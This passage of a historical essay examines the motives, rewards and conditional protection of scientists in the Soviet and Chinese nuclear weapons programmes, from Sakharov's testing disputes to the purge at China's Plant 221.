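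The rewards may have separated atomic scientists from colleagues elsewhere, but this is a guess, and there is no evidence that anyone intended it. The fence and the secrecy rules already accounted for most of this separation. The 1949 awards were secret, so a prize-winner could not properly explain his new car to a friend at another institute. They also gave very little recognition to a scientist who wanted it, as Kapitsa later told Khrushchev he did.

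Privileges do not seem to have ended many ties among senior physicists in Moscow. Aleksandrov and Vavilov helped Kapitsa during his disgrace, although both had a great deal to lose. The friends who dropped him were afraid or under orders, which would have been reason enough even if they had no privileges to protect.

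## Belief in the bomb and the protection it gave

Andrei Sakharov and many of his colleagues seem to have wanted the bomb to work. In the summer of 1948, within about two months of being ordered into Tamm's group, Sakharov worked out the principle of the *sloyka*. Neither money nor fear explains this very well. The prize decree did not cover such an idea, and if he had only been frightened, he could have helped check Zeldovich's calculation and done nothing more.

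### What the scientists said about their motives

Sakharov left the fullest account, in memoirs published in 1990. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes the main passage. He wrote that he had no real choice about joining, but that the energy he brought to the task was his own. One reason for it was the chance to do "superb physics", since the reaction that powers the stars was taking shape on his desk. But he said he could easily have found another problem in theoretical physics to amuse him, and that his main reason was "the inner certainty that this work was indispensable".

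This certainty came largely from the war. Sakharov had spent part of it as an engineer in an ammunition factory, where he invented a device for testing the cores of bullets. When he joined the project, the United States still had the only atomic bombs, and he believed that a Soviet bomb would make another war less likely. He also recalled that the group worked harder because they did not want the sacrifices of a poor and hungry country to be in vain. He wrote that his position in those years was practically a mirror image of that of Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed for an American hydrogen bomb.

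The evidence about other people is thinner. Sakharov thought that Tamm and the rest of the group shared his certainty, but this was his impression rather than their testimony. Khariton had as much reason as anyone to hate the state, since his father died in one of Stalin's labour camps, according to The Independent's *Obituary*. Yet he was scientific director at Sarov for 46 years. He considered Beria a superb organiser and a terrible man, but neither opinion explains why he stayed. Siddiqi writes that most of the leading scientists in the biographies he reviewed wanted to improve the Soviet system, not destroy it. He adds that thousands of less famous scientists undoubtedly experienced life differently.

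Even the most senior people had something to fear. Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Beria sent two leading mathematicians, Mikhail Lavrentyev and Alexander Ilyushin, to KB-11. The Independent reports that they were apparently there to replace Khariton and his deputy if the test failed.

These motives are hard to separate because in 1948 they all led to the same conduct. A physicist would have worked late out of fear of the Americans, fear of Beria or love of the problem. The physicists wrote their memoirs decades later, when they knew how events had turned out and which motives would look best.

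Sakharov was unusually frank about his own belief. After Stalin died in March 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife that he was "under the influence of a great man's death", words he soon blushed to remember. He already knew about the arrests and the torture. He later explained that he had given so much to the cause that he was creating "an illusory world to justify myself". If he was right, some of his belief came from doing the work. The order of events fits this explanation, because he had turned down the project's earlier offers in favor of pure physics, even though the war was more recent then and the United States already had its monopoly on the bomb.

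Honest memoirs can also get facts wrong. Sakharov recalled thinking up a giant nuclear torpedo for attacking ports, and feeling ashamed when a rear admiral was shocked by it. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* points out that the idea was not his and that Stalin had endorsed it in 1952. The story is better evidence of how Sakharov later judged himself than of what happened.

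Beria's arrest weakened one of the motives for working on the bomb, fear. Landau and Tamm both left weapons work within two years of the arrest, so fear may have helped to keep them there. Sakharov stayed for another fifteen years, which fear of Beria cannot explain.

The London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*, a critical review of Sakharov's memoirs, objects that even after he understood what Khrushchev's and Brezhnev's regimes were like, he showed no sign of asking whether it had been wise to give them such weapons. Sakharov partly conceded this. He wrote that he was not at all sure the balance of terror had prevented a third world war, and that in the early years "the question didn't even arise", so he would have needed very little forcing to work on the bomb.

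### Conditional protection

Some scientists who believed in the bomb disapproved of other things the state did, and some of them said so. What happened to those who spoke up depended largely on how important they were to the project.

**Conditional protection** is safety from persecution that lasts only while the state needs a person's work. For example, a security officer might open a file on a chemist who has told a joke about Stalin. If the chemist's director says that nobody else can get the plutonium process running by spring, the officer keeps the file but does not act on it. The chemist is safe until the process works or someone else learns to run it.

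Sakharov had this kind of protection almost from the start. In the autumn of 1948, a state security general invited him to join the Communist Party. Sakharov answered that some of the party's past actions seemed wrong to him, and condemned the arrests of innocent people and the brutal campaign against richer peasants. According to Sakharov.space, such words could have had serious consequences for anyone else, but the authorities left him alone.

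Lev Altshuler, a physicist at KB-11 who studied how materials behave under the pressure of an explosion, came closer to losing his place. In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics, had arranged for the Academy of Agricultural Sciences to proclaim his doctrine the winner. Defending genetics after that meant contradicting the party. About two years later a commission came to Sarov to check the reliability of the senior staff. By Sakharov's account, its members asked Sakharov about the chromosome theory of heredity, and they let it pass when he said the theory was scientifically correct. A few weeks later Altshuler gave much the same answer and faced dismissal.

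Sakharov and the physicist Yevgeny Zababakhin went to Zavenyagin on Altshuler's behalf. Zavenyagin called the answer hooliganism but agreed to do nothing for the time being, since Altshuler was useful. In another version, Khariton telephoned Beria, who asked whether he really needed Altshuler and gave way when Khariton said yes. Both versions may be true. They come from colleagues' recollections, but The Independent also says Khariton was one of the few people who could ring Beria and tell him not to exile someone he needed.

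Altshuler kept his post. He and Sakharov had committed the same offence within a few weeks of each other, but Sakharov's reputation protected him without anyone having to ask, while Altshuler needed three colleagues to vouch for his usefulness. A technician who gave the same answer would probably have had nobody to call on his behalf.

Vitaly Ginzburg recalls in *Vitaly L. Ginzburg* that he had known Altshuler since the early 1930s, when they worked in the same X-ray laboratory. Ginzburg's protection did not extend to his wife, Nina Ermakova. The secret police had arrested her in 1944, when she was a mathematics student, along with a group of young people whom they accused of planning to shoot Stalin from a window of her flat on the Arbat, a Moscow street. The police found out only after the arrest that her room did not face the Arbat. They dropped the terrorism charge, and a special board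 sentenced her without trial to three years for anti-Soviet activity.

An amnesty freed her in September 1945, but she could not live in Moscow or several other major cities. She chose Gorky, but the authorities would register her only in a village across the Volga. In October 1949 a launch crossing the river capsized with about 250 people on board, and she was one of about 13 survivors. The authorities then let her register in Gorky itself, after the physicist Alexander Andronov petitioned for her.

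While Ginzburg was working on the hydrogen bomb, he applied every year to bring his wife to Moscow, and officials refused every time. The state overlooked his marriage to a convicted enemy because it needed him, but even suggesting the lithium fuel did not get him a residence permit for her. The ordinary rules for former prisoners are enough to explain the refusals, and nothing indicates that anyone kept her away as a hold over him. She moved to Moscow only after another amnesty in 1953, and the state cleared her name in 1956.

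### Did the bomb save physics?

Landau reportedly said that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. Vizgin (1999) takes the idea seriously in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*. He argues that physicists used the bomb project to shield physics from ideological attack in the 1940s and 1950s, and so spared it what had happened to biology.

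The best-known episode is a national conference that was due to open on 21 March 1949. Kojevnikov (1996) reconstructed its planning from the archives in *President of Stalin's Academy*. Lysenko's victory had encouraged physicists at Moscow University, who had long resented the better-placed physicists of the Academy of Sciences. Over three months, a committee held more than forty sessions, looking for philosophical "idealism" and lack of patriotism in colleagues' work. It booked a hall for 600 people, approved nearly all the speeches in advance and told two physicists, Yakov Frenkel and Moisei Markov, to rewrite theirs to criticize their own mistakes.

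In its draft resolution, the committee accused Landau and Ioffe of grovelling to the West, and Kapitsa of "cosmopolitanism", a charge that officials used at the time mostly against Jews. It also asked for more research money for the universities and new editors for the journals. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics but would not have banned relativity or quantum mechanics. The threat was therefore smaller than in the usual story, but still serious for the people named.

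The conference never met. According to physicists' folklore, Kurchatov stopped it by warning Beria, and perhaps Stalin, that it would harm work on the bomb. In one version, from Kurchatov's deputy Igor Golovin, Beria proposed a purge of the suspect theories, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb was based on them. Holloway accepts the Kurchatov story in *Stalin and the Bomb*.

Kojevnikov found no document to support this account and gives reasons to doubt it. Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb, so his position was not secure. Nobody could safely argue, even in private, that correct philosophy might damage correct physics. The decision came from the Secretariat of the party's Central Committee, with no sign that Beria or Stalin was involved. On 2 April the minister of higher education proposed 10 May as a new date. A propaganda official recommended a postponement without naming a date, and on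 9 April the secretaries approved this, apparently without much thought. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet manoeuvre by Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy, who seems to have been at the meeting on other business.

His case against the folklore is good, but his own explanation is also circumstantial, and it fits the decision in April better than the missed date in March. The March date may have been missed because Vavilov had not finished the main speech. A word from Kurchatov would also explain it, and a telephone call to Beria might have left no written record. Other historians have suggested that the organisers worried about secrecy, or that Vavilov's side had begun to win the argument.

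Kojevnikov also says that the critics left bomb project staff alone, which would have given them some protection. This cannot be quite right, since the resolution attacked Landau, who had been working for the project since 1946. The university physicists may not have known about his work, in which case secrecy weakened the protection. The committee failed to agree on accusations against Tamm, who was then working on the hydrogen bomb, but it also failed to agree on accusations against Vladimir Fock.

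Physics might have survived even without the bomb, because the outcomes of these ideological campaigns were erratic. In June 1950, for example, Stalin himself intervened in linguistics, abandoned the "revolutionary" doctrine that had been the field's equivalent of Lysenko's, and restored the conventional theory.

The evidence that the bomb protected physicists is stronger for 1952. That June a naval newspaper printed an attack on "reactionary Einsteinism" by the philosopher Alexander Maksimov. In December eleven physicists, including Landau, Tamm, Sakharov and Alikhanov, wrote to Beria that the article was ignorant, and that relativity and quantum theory were the basis of atomic technology. Kurchatov backed them. Kojevnikov thinks Kurchatov could not have made this argument in 1949. The physicists could make it in 1952 perhaps because the Soviet Union had by then tested a bomb, and because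 they blamed one philosopher and not philosophy itself. According to Sakharov.space, their letter headed off a purge. But Stalin died less than three months later, and nobody can say what would have happened if he had lived.

The bomb clearly protected particular people the project needed. The claim that it saved the whole discipline is plausible for 1952 but doubtful for 1949.

### Access without a veto

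If any Soviet scientist had power over what the state did because it needed him, it should have been Sakharov. By 1961 he had designed the country's main thermonuclear weapons and could reach Khrushchev by a special government telephone line. He used this access to oppose nuclear tests.

Sakharov had learned early that his employers did not want his advice about the use of his weapons. At a banquet after a successful test in November 1955, he proposed a toast that the devices should always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the test's military director, answered with an obscene joke implying that scientists should make the bombs and let others aim them.

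Sakharov's objection to testing began with a calculation for an article that Kurchatov requested in 1957. The article was to denounce the American "clean bomb", which was supposed to produce little fallout. Sakharov assumed that any dose of radiation can do harm, so even a tiny dose to everyone in the world would kill some people. He estimated that the radioactive carbon from one megaton of even a clean bomb would cause 6,600 deaths over 8,000 years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The conclusion suited Khrushchev, who had just announced a halt to Soviet tests, and he personally approved a popular version for publication abroad.

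Later in 1958 Khrushchev ordered nuclear tests to resume, and Sakharov proposed what he saw as a practical alternative. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces the plan from his memoirs. The Soviet Union would wait a year, redesign the devices due for testing so that it could deploy them untested, and invest in computers and laboratory experiments to replace explosions. Kurchatov presented the plan to Khrushchev, who rejected it.

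On 10 July 1961, after another pause in testing, Khrushchev told the weapons scientists that tests would resume. In an account in The New York Review of Books, Sakharov connects the tests with Khrushchev's policy on Germany, where the Berlin Wall went up that summer. Sakharov was the only one of the scientists who openly objected. He passed Khrushchev a note saying that new tests would undermine the disarmament talks and start a new round of the arms race. Khrushchev put the note in his pocket and invited everyone to dinner, where he lectured Sakharov for half an hour or more. He said that Sakharov had moved from science into politics, and told him, "You make your bombs and test them, and we won't interfere with you."

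Khrushchev did not punish him for the note, which shows how much freedom Sakharov had to speak. But Sakharov then did as he was told. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, which he had helped to develop. Its yield was more than 57 megatons, according to sakharov.space. Sakharov's estimate of 6,600 deaths per megaton implies about 376,000 deaths from that test. He had some control over the design, and had roughly halved the planned yield of over 100 megatons to limit the harm. By his arithmetic, this saved several hundred thousand lives. A few months later Khrushchev gave him his third Hero's medal and embraced him.

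Sakharov's failure in 1962 was worse because he was arguing about a technical matter on which he was the expert. KB-11 and a rival weapons institute in the Urals, headed by Zababakhin, had independently designed almost the same device. Sakharov thought that testing both was pointless and would double the number of deaths. He asked Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, to cancel one test, but Slavsky refused. Sakharov then told Zababakhin that he was willing to give up KB-11's test.

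The rival device exploded on 25 September with the expected yield. The ministry scheduled the second test anyway, and Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev to try to stop it, without success. Slavsky secretly moved the test forward by several hours so that Sakharov could not interfere, and it took place on 27 September. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He called it the most terrible lesson of his life, that "you can't sit on two chairs at once".

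Sakharov had better luck the following year. His colleague Viktor Adamsky suggested a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where inspectors would have trouble detecting them. Sakharov used his connections to get the proposal to the leadership quickly, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in August 1963. He was proud of his part in it. But President Eisenhower had proposed a similar ban years earlier and Khrushchev had rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had since given Khrushchev reasons of his own to agree. Sakharov's access seems to have made a difference when he brought leaders ideas they were ready to accept.

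Sakharov never tried refusing to work, so none of this proves that he could not have. If he had walked out in July 1961, he would probably have kept his liberty. The state knew his value by then, but it could have replaced him much more easily than in 1948, because KB-11 had other capable designers and the Urals institute was almost as good. In 1948 he had not yet thought of the *sloyka*, and nobody, including Sakharov himself, knew what he was worth, so he could not have bargained with it.

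Sakharov stayed at Sarov after 1963 partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in some future crisis. This was a reasonable argument for staying, but it also kept a gifted designer working for a government that had repeatedly overruled him. In 1987, Lev Altshuler told Sakharov that he was on the top floor of power. Sakharov replied that he was next to the top floor, "on the other side of the window". Lev's son thinks the joke describes Sakharov's whole career (Altshuler 2021, *The genius of a design engineer*).

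Sakharov lost some of his protection when he began to speak out about how other people were treated. In 1967 he wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, in defence of imprisoned dissidents. Time's *Sakharov* reports that this angered Slavsky, who called him a good scientist but objected to his politics. The authorities cut his salary and took away one of his administrative posts. On 10 July 1968 he heard on a foreign radio station that a Dutch newspaper had published his essay on peace and intellectual freedom. The next morning he told Khariton, who looked crushed, and flew to Moscow. In his memoirs, which Time excerpted, he says that he never set foot in his office again. The state no longer needed his work, but he remained free until 1980, probably protected by his fame, as Kapitsa had been.

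## Control and protection of scientists in China's weapons programme

China's leaders gave their weapons scientists conditional protection similar to what kept Altshuler in his job at Sarov, but did so during political campaigns aimed at educated people. They decided to build a bomb on 15 January 1955. Their scientists tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a full-scale hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967. The protection worked fairly well until the hydrogen bomb test and then partly failed.

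### The programme and its patrons

The Second Ministry of Machine Building, which took that name in 1958, ran the nuclear part of the weapons programme. In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply technical documents and a sample bomb, but in June 1959 it broke the agreement. Wang Jingheng, a former director of the weapons plant in Qinghai province, wrote in a memoir in the magazine *Yanhuang Chunqiu* (2010) that the Soviet Union then withdrew 233 specialists from China's nuclear industry. Premier Zhou Enlai said that China would start from the beginning and allow itself eight years to build a bomb.

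Marshal Nie Rongzhen, a vice-premier, was the programme's main patron. He headed the defence science commission, which also oversaw the missile work led by Qian Xuesen. The United States had kept Qian from leaving for five years before letting him go to China in 1955, so communist states were not the only ones that stopped scientists from leaving. In September 1963, Nie told the designers to plan for a hydrogen bomb and smaller warheads as soon as the first bomb, still a year away, had exploded. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) reports that he later supervised the first test of a two-stage hydrogen device.

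In November 1962 the leadership set up a Central Special Committee to speed up the work. Zhou chaired it, and the other members were seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. Like Beria's Special Committee, it could make other parts of the government cooperate, and Wang Jingheng says more than 900 factories, institutes and universities took part. But Zhou did not run the secret police as Beria had, and this mattered a great deal after 1966.

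### How the state assigned and hid its staff

The physicist Wang Ganchang had recently come home from the international nuclear institute at Dubna, near Moscow, when the minister, Liu Jie, passed on Zhou's request that he help develop the atomic bomb. Liu gave him three days to think about it, but Wang Ganchang answered at once that he would give himself to the country. He took the name Wang Jing and disappeared from public view for 17 years, until the government made him a vice-minister in 1978.

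Wang Ganchang had three days to answer, more than Sakharov got in 1948. But he may not have been free to refuse, because the request came from the premier. Wang Jingheng tells the story as an example of devotion and does not discuss whether refusal was possible.

Deng Jiaxian, who had a doctorate from Purdue University in Indiana, was 34 when he joined the programme in 1958. According to his wife, he told her that he was changing jobs but could not say where he was going or what he would do there. He directed the theoretical division that designed the first bomb. That division stayed in Beijing when most of the other research staff moved to Qinghai in 1963, so he lived with his wife for part of the time he was keeping his work secret from her. The Chinese press did not name him as a weapons designer until 1986, a few weeks before he died of cancer.

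Most people had less say than Wang Ganchang. In 1960 and 1962 the leadership transferred 105 experts and another 126 professors, engineers and other staff from institutes and ministries around the country. Builders came in much larger numbers, including 6,400 young people from Henan province. In *Factory 221*, Liu (2015) describes Dong Zhiyong, a 22-year-old transport worker who reached the Qinghai base in 1958 expecting to grow potatoes. A person in his position could not refuse on principle because he did not know what he was being asked to do.

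The base, later called Plant 221, stood on the Jinyintan grassland, more than 3,000 metres above sea level. Yin Shusheng, a former police official in the province, describes its rules in a 2012 article, translated as Yin (2021), *The Agony of Jinyintan*. Units could not discuss their work with one another and had to take different routes to their workplaces. Soldiers guarded every building. The police read all letters in and out, and families did not know where their relatives worked. People who let a secret slip, usually by accident, might only be criticised or transferred, but could also be sent to a labour camp.

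Yin adds that most employees and technicians still did not know in October 1964 what they had been making. This could easily be true of drivers, cooks and builders, but it is hard to believe of people who machined uranium or cast explosive charges.

The state treated the people who already lived on the grassland as an obstacle. In 1958 the local police arrested more than 700 Tibetan and Mongolian herders, most of them members of wolf-hunting teams that the county government organised, and accused them of plotting a rebellion. Seventeen died under interrogation. That October, officials began to expel 9,325 people, giving them at most two or three days' notice. Yin counts 304 deaths among the 2,183 people sent to one county and more than 400 among the 2,649 sent to another. He investigated these events for the police in 1963, but county officials would not let his team visit the settlements,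 so he relied on lists, earlier reports and letters of appeal.

### Campaigns, famine and relief, 1957 to 1962

In the spring of 1957 Mao Zedong invited educated people to criticise the party, and in the summer he began to punish them for it. Officials labelled at least 550,000 people "rightists" in this Anti-Rightist Campaign. At Peking University, which trained many of the country's physicists, they labelled 589 students and 110 staff by early 1958, about 7 per cent of everyone there, according to *Seven Peking University "Rightists" Sentenced to Death* (2010). These figures don't show how many people were labelled in the weapons programme, which was then very small. But a label would normally have ruled a young physicist out of secret work, so the campaign must have reduced the number of possible recruits.

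Some senior scientists fared better. In September 1957 the party's Central Committee told officials to deal carefully with natural scientists who had important achievements, especially those who had recently returned from abroad. The committee was protecting these scientists because they were useful, and students had few achievements that would qualify them for the same protection.

The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward reached the Qinghai base in the winter of 1960. Wang Jingheng, who arrived that January or soon after, says the monthly ration for officials was 12 kilograms of grain, mostly coarse barley and millet flour, and about 10 grams of oil. Pickles and cabbage soup made up the rest. Nine out of ten staff had oedema, swelling caused by severe hunger. The base's party committee held to Mao's instruction that work on advanced weapons must continue, and sent teams to plant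 crops and to fish in Qinghai Lake.

Nie reported the hunger to Zhou, who went to a meeting of the military leadership and collected at most a few thousand tonnes of soya beans, tinned food and pickles for the bases in the north-west. Qinghai supplied more than 20,000 cattle and sheep, but it was one of the provinces the famine hit hardest, so those animals came from people who were starving too. The base's leaders moved into tents and gave the first proper buildings to the technical staff.

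Political relief came in July 1961, when the Central Committee approved Nie's Fourteen Articles on scientific work. In response to a common complaint that meetings and manual labour left no time for research, scientists were to have five working days out of six for their own work. The articles also lowered the political standard, so that a scientist counted as sufficiently "red" if he supported the party and socialism and put his knowledge at their service. Officials were not to treat a disagreement about science as a political offence. In March 1962 Zhou and the foreign minister, Chen Yi, went further at a conference in Guangzhou, where they told scientists that they belonged to the working people. Chen said it was time to remove the label "bourgeois intellectual".

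Mao never properly endorsed this, and by that autumn he was again stressing class struggle. The weapons designers probably kept more of their research time than university scientists did, because they had a deadline that Mao cared about. Nobody can now separate any effect the Fourteen Articles had on the success of October 1964 from the effects of the easing famine and of the Central Special Committee, which began to direct resources to the project shortly after the articles appeared.

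### How the hydrogen bomb escaped the Cultural Revolution

In August 1966, three months after Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, the party's Central Committee adopted rules for it. The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* quotes the rule on scientists, under which officials should take "special care" of those who had made contributions, as long as they were patriotic, worked hard, did not oppose the party and had no illicit relations with any foreign country. The last condition seriously weakened this protection in the weapons programme, whose senior people had trained in America, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union.

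The rule did not cover the officials who were supposed to protect the scientists. Luo Shunchu, Nie's deputy at the defence science commission, gives his account in the same issue of *Yanhuang Chunqiu* as Wang Jingheng. From 25 August to 21 September 1966, students from Beijing's aeronautics institute camped outside the Defence Ministry, demanding that the commission hand over Zhao Ruzhang, an official who had led a team sent to run the Cultural Revolution on their campus. Nie wanted the students to go home, but the radicals around Mao backed them.

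The students later snatched Zhao Ruzhang's notebook and found Nie's remark that he suspected there were bad people in their group. Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, sent word that the commission should not push Nie into the front line. On 8 October the radicals tried to have Luo branded an enemy of the party. Several marshals refused, and the two sides agreed to suspend him instead. Luo was defending his own conduct and may have told the story in his own favour. But he did lose his post, so within five months Nie could no longer protect his own deputy.

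Nie could still protect work on the hydrogen bomb. In January 1967 Peng Huanwu, one of the programme's scientific leaders, guessed that France would test one that year, and the designers moved their own test forward from October to July. On 12 February managers met at Plant 221 to plan for the earlier date. Some pupils from the plant's technical school had just joined the factional fighting in Xining, the provincial capital. On the second day Nie sent an aircraft and moved the meeting to Beijing.

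Zhou then approved military control of the plant. On 29 May Mao agreed to suspend the posters, mass debates and similar activities there, and a week later the staff finished assembling the bomb. Zhang writes that the wish to beat France eased quarrels that had begun to divide the staff of Deng's theoretical division. The bomb went off on 17 June. The protection worked for these few months, but keeping one plant running required a marshal's aircraft, the premier's order and the chairman's approval.

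### Zhou's list and the deaths of 1968

Yao Tongbin, a 45-year-old metallurgist who had returned from West Germany in 1957, directed the missile ministry's materials institute. On 8 June 1968, during fighting between two factions of the ministry's employees, members of one faction beat him to death.

According to the usual Chinese account, Zhou then ordered officials to list the most important defence scientists and to protect them, with armed force if necessary. If this is right, the list came two years after the Cultural Revolution began, in response to the killing of a man who would have belonged on it, although people sometimes write as if it had existed from the start. Zhou did write an earlier protection list, on 30 August 1966, but it named public figures such as Song Qingling, the widow of the republic's founder, Sun Yat-sen.

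Zhao Jiuzhang, a geophysicist who had pressed for a Chinese satellite and led its early design, died that October. The reference article *Cultural Revolution* includes both men in a list of scholars and scientists who "were killed". That is accurate for Yao, but Zhao is generally thought to have been driven to suicide by months of denunciation, taking an overdose of sleeping pills. He worked for the Academy of Sciences, not the missile ministry, and it is unclear whether Zhou's list covered him.

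Physicists outside weapons work had no such list. Wang Youqin (2006) records in *Five Victims of the Cultural Revolution Who Had Studied at the University of Chicago* that Rao Yutai of Peking University hanged himself on 16 October 1968. His colleague Ye Qisun, who had taught Wang Ganchang, spent a year and a half in prison and lost his sanity for a time. Weapons scientists may have been safer on average, since many of the best known survived, but individual cases are not enough to measure the difference.

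### The purge at Plant 221

The worst violence inside the nuclear programme began in late 1969, more than two years after the hydrogen bomb test. China feared war with the Soviet Union and was hurrying to move its weapons work to safer places inland. Plant 221 was then the country's main centre for making nuclear weapons, according to FAS's *Northwest Nuclear Weapons Research and Design Academy*. During the move, a cable at the power station short-circuited and exploded, some secret papers appeared to be missing, and an explosive component blew up in a workshop.

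Wang Jingheng regards all three incidents as ordinary accidents. Huang Yongsheng, an ally of the defence minister Lin Biao, sent two officers, Zhao Qimin and Zhao Dengcheng, to investigate. The officers told a meeting that enemies at home and abroad had planned the incidents as sabotage. They also said they had authority to execute people first and report afterwards. They stopped all letters, home leave and family visits, and treated staff who had studied abroad as spies and groups of friends as counter-revolutionary cliques.

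According to Wang Jingheng, the investigators persecuted more than 4,000 employees in just under two years. They left more than 310 injured or disabled, drove more than 40 to suicide and had five shot on invented charges. They investigated over 80 per cent of the managers from workshop level up, and 90 per cent of the senior and middle-ranking technical staff.

Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked at the plant in the 1960s, gives similar totals. In *Where China Built Its Bomb, Dark Memories Haunt the Ruins* (Buckley and Wu, 2018), a New York Times report that also appeared in The Independent as *Plant 221*, he said that officials interrogated about 4,000 people and that about 50 were executed, beaten to death or driven to suicide. He saw interrogators club Qian Jin, one of the plant's leading scientists, who died a few days later. Wang Jingheng's figures add up to at least 45 deaths and do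 not list beatings as a cause, so the two counts are compatible. They may not be independent, though, since Wei could have read the memoir or drawn on the same internal figures. Yin repeats Wang Jingheng's numbers.

Wang Jingheng had little reason to exaggerate the purge at his plant, since he otherwise firmly defends its record. He says that nobody who handled radioactive material there ever fell ill from it, while Wei and other veterans say that workers lacked proper protection and medical care.

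Official accounts of the site have been less frank. *Once Secret, China's Atomic City Opens Its Doors to History* (Wang Yushi and Zheng Siyu, 2026) describes how visitors can now walk through the old workshops and see reconstructed scenes of the early workers' lives. In 2018 the site's museum did not mention the purge, and former plant officials had urged Wei not to dwell on it.

The 4,000 victims were a minority of the site's population, which was as large as 30,000, but few of the senior technical staff escaped. In the campaigns of 1957 and 1966, achievement had been a reason for leniency. At Plant 221 it drew the investigators' attention, because the people who knew the most could have done the most damage, and many of them had lived abroad. The exception to leniency for "illicit relations" with foreign countries now applied in almost every case.

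The purge stopped because the investigators lost their patron, Lin Biao, who died in a plane crash on 13 September 1971 after an alleged plot against Mao. The authorities demoted Zhao Qimin and put Zhao Dengcheng on trial. A team from Beijing didn't arrive to settle the cases at the plant until February 1974. It cleared the victims in little more than two months, which suggests that the evidence against them was weak.

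### What the violence did to the schedule

The first hydrogen bomb came early. The table compares the plans that Wang Jingheng and Zhang report with what happened.

| Test | Planned for | Date | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | 1964, or early 1965 at the latest | 16 October 1964 | About 20 |
| Atomic bomb boosted with fusion fuel | June 1966 | 9 May 1966 | 220 |
| Two-stage hydrogen device, reduced yield | Late 1966 | 28 December 1966 | 122 |
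| Full-scale hydrogen bomb | End of 1967 or early 1968 | 17 June 1967 | 3,300 |

The Cultural Revolution slowed design of the two-stage device as the turmoil spread after May 1966, and the designers did not settle the final test plan until November. They still met their deadline, partly by luck, because the decisive choice had come just in time. In December 1965 the deputy minister, Liu Xiyao, had made the new two-stage design the programme's main goal almost as soon as he heard it explained. Its inventor, Yu Min, later said that this quick decision kept the Cultural Revolution from delaying the bomb.

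The effect of the later violence is harder to see. China went on testing about once a year, with no obvious gap during the purge. It launched its first satellite in April 1970, eighteen months after Zhao Jiuzhang's death. Much of the design work was finished by then, so the loss may instead have prevented later satellites from being built.

The purge probably did more harm to production than to testing. Plant 221 must have lost a great deal of work while most of its experienced engineers were under investigation for up to two years. Wang Jingheng says that the plant completed its task of producing weapons in quantity only in 1975, after the team from Beijing had united the staff and dealt with production problems. But the plant was also moving people and equipment to Sichuan in those years, which would have caused delays even without a purge. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the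 delay each caused.

The loss of the purge's victims could also have seriously harmed the programme without delaying any test. By 1969 the state had several design groups and a proven hydrogen bomb. In 1965, before it had a working design or anyone who could replace Yu Min, the same purge might well have delayed the programme by years.

### Did anyone refuse?

Wang Jingheng's memoir and Zhang's history do not mention any scientist who refused to work on the bomb, and neither does Yin. This is weak evidence that nobody did. Zhang was writing about physics, and Wang Jingheng was proud of his plant. Neither the history nor the memoir would have recorded someone who turned down a transfer by pleading illness or an unfinished project, as Terletsky did in Moscow in 1943. Many employees learned what the work was only after they had arrived, if they learned it at all.

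There is good evidence that at least one important scientist, Yu Min, did more than the state asked. In the autumn of 1965 he went with more than 50 researchers to use a computer in Shanghai. His superiors had told him to improve a boosted bomb, in which layers of fusion fuel surround a fission core, much as in Sakharov's *sloyka*. The group raised the calculated yield to 830 kilotons, in a bomb weighing eight tonnes.

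Yu saw that this kind of design would never become a true hydrogen bomb. Its fuel made tritium too slowly, so the bomb would fly apart before fusion could sustain itself. Then a programmer, Liu Yuqin, entered the wrong mass for the fuel, and the calculation gave a yield of three megatons. The team soon found the mistake, but it suggested that the fuel had to be much denser. Yu worked out how to compress it with the energy of a separate fission bomb. Calculations in early November confirmed the idea, while part of the group kept working on the design it had been sent to improve.

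Yu is said to have preferred basic research to weapons when he joined the programme in 1961, yet he gave it an idea that no superior could have ordered, as Sakharov had done for the Soviet project in 1948. A reluctant physicist could have merely improved the boosted bomb without anyone complaining, because the Central Special Committee had approved a device of only 700 kilotons.

### China and the Soviet Union compared

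The two states differed most clearly in their use of prison institutes. China does not seem to have used any for its bomb. Neither Wang Jingheng nor Yin mentions one, and Yin, as a police official in Qinghai, would have been well placed to hear of one at Plant 221. This may be because Beria already had imprisoned specialists to draw on when the Soviet bomb project began, whereas China had few nuclear specialists in 1955 and the worst persecution of its weapons scientists came after they had built the bomb. When investigators detained technical staff at the plant, they were seeking confessions rather than designs.

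Material reward mattered far less in China than in the Soviet project, where Kurchatov received a million roubles. In a well-known and possibly embellished story, the physicist Chen Ning Yang asked his old friend Deng Jiaxian what he had received for the two bombs. Deng answered ten yuan for the atomic bomb and ten for the hydrogen bomb. These were his shares of a national prize that the state awarded in the 1980s, and together they came to roughly a week's average pay.

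Food was the exception. Zhou's soya beans and the province's cattle may have meant more to the staff in Qinghai in 1960 than a dacha did to a Moscow professor. But the food kept people alive and able to work, which is different from rewarding them for a result.

Both governments appealed to patriotism, and in both countries many scientists seem to have needed little persuasion. Sakharov was moved by his memory of the German invasion and his fear of an American monopoly. In China, scientists were responding to American nuclear threats and a recent grievance against Moscow. Liu Jie gave the first Chinese bomb the code number 596 for June 1959, when the Soviet Union wrote to say that it would not send the promised sample.

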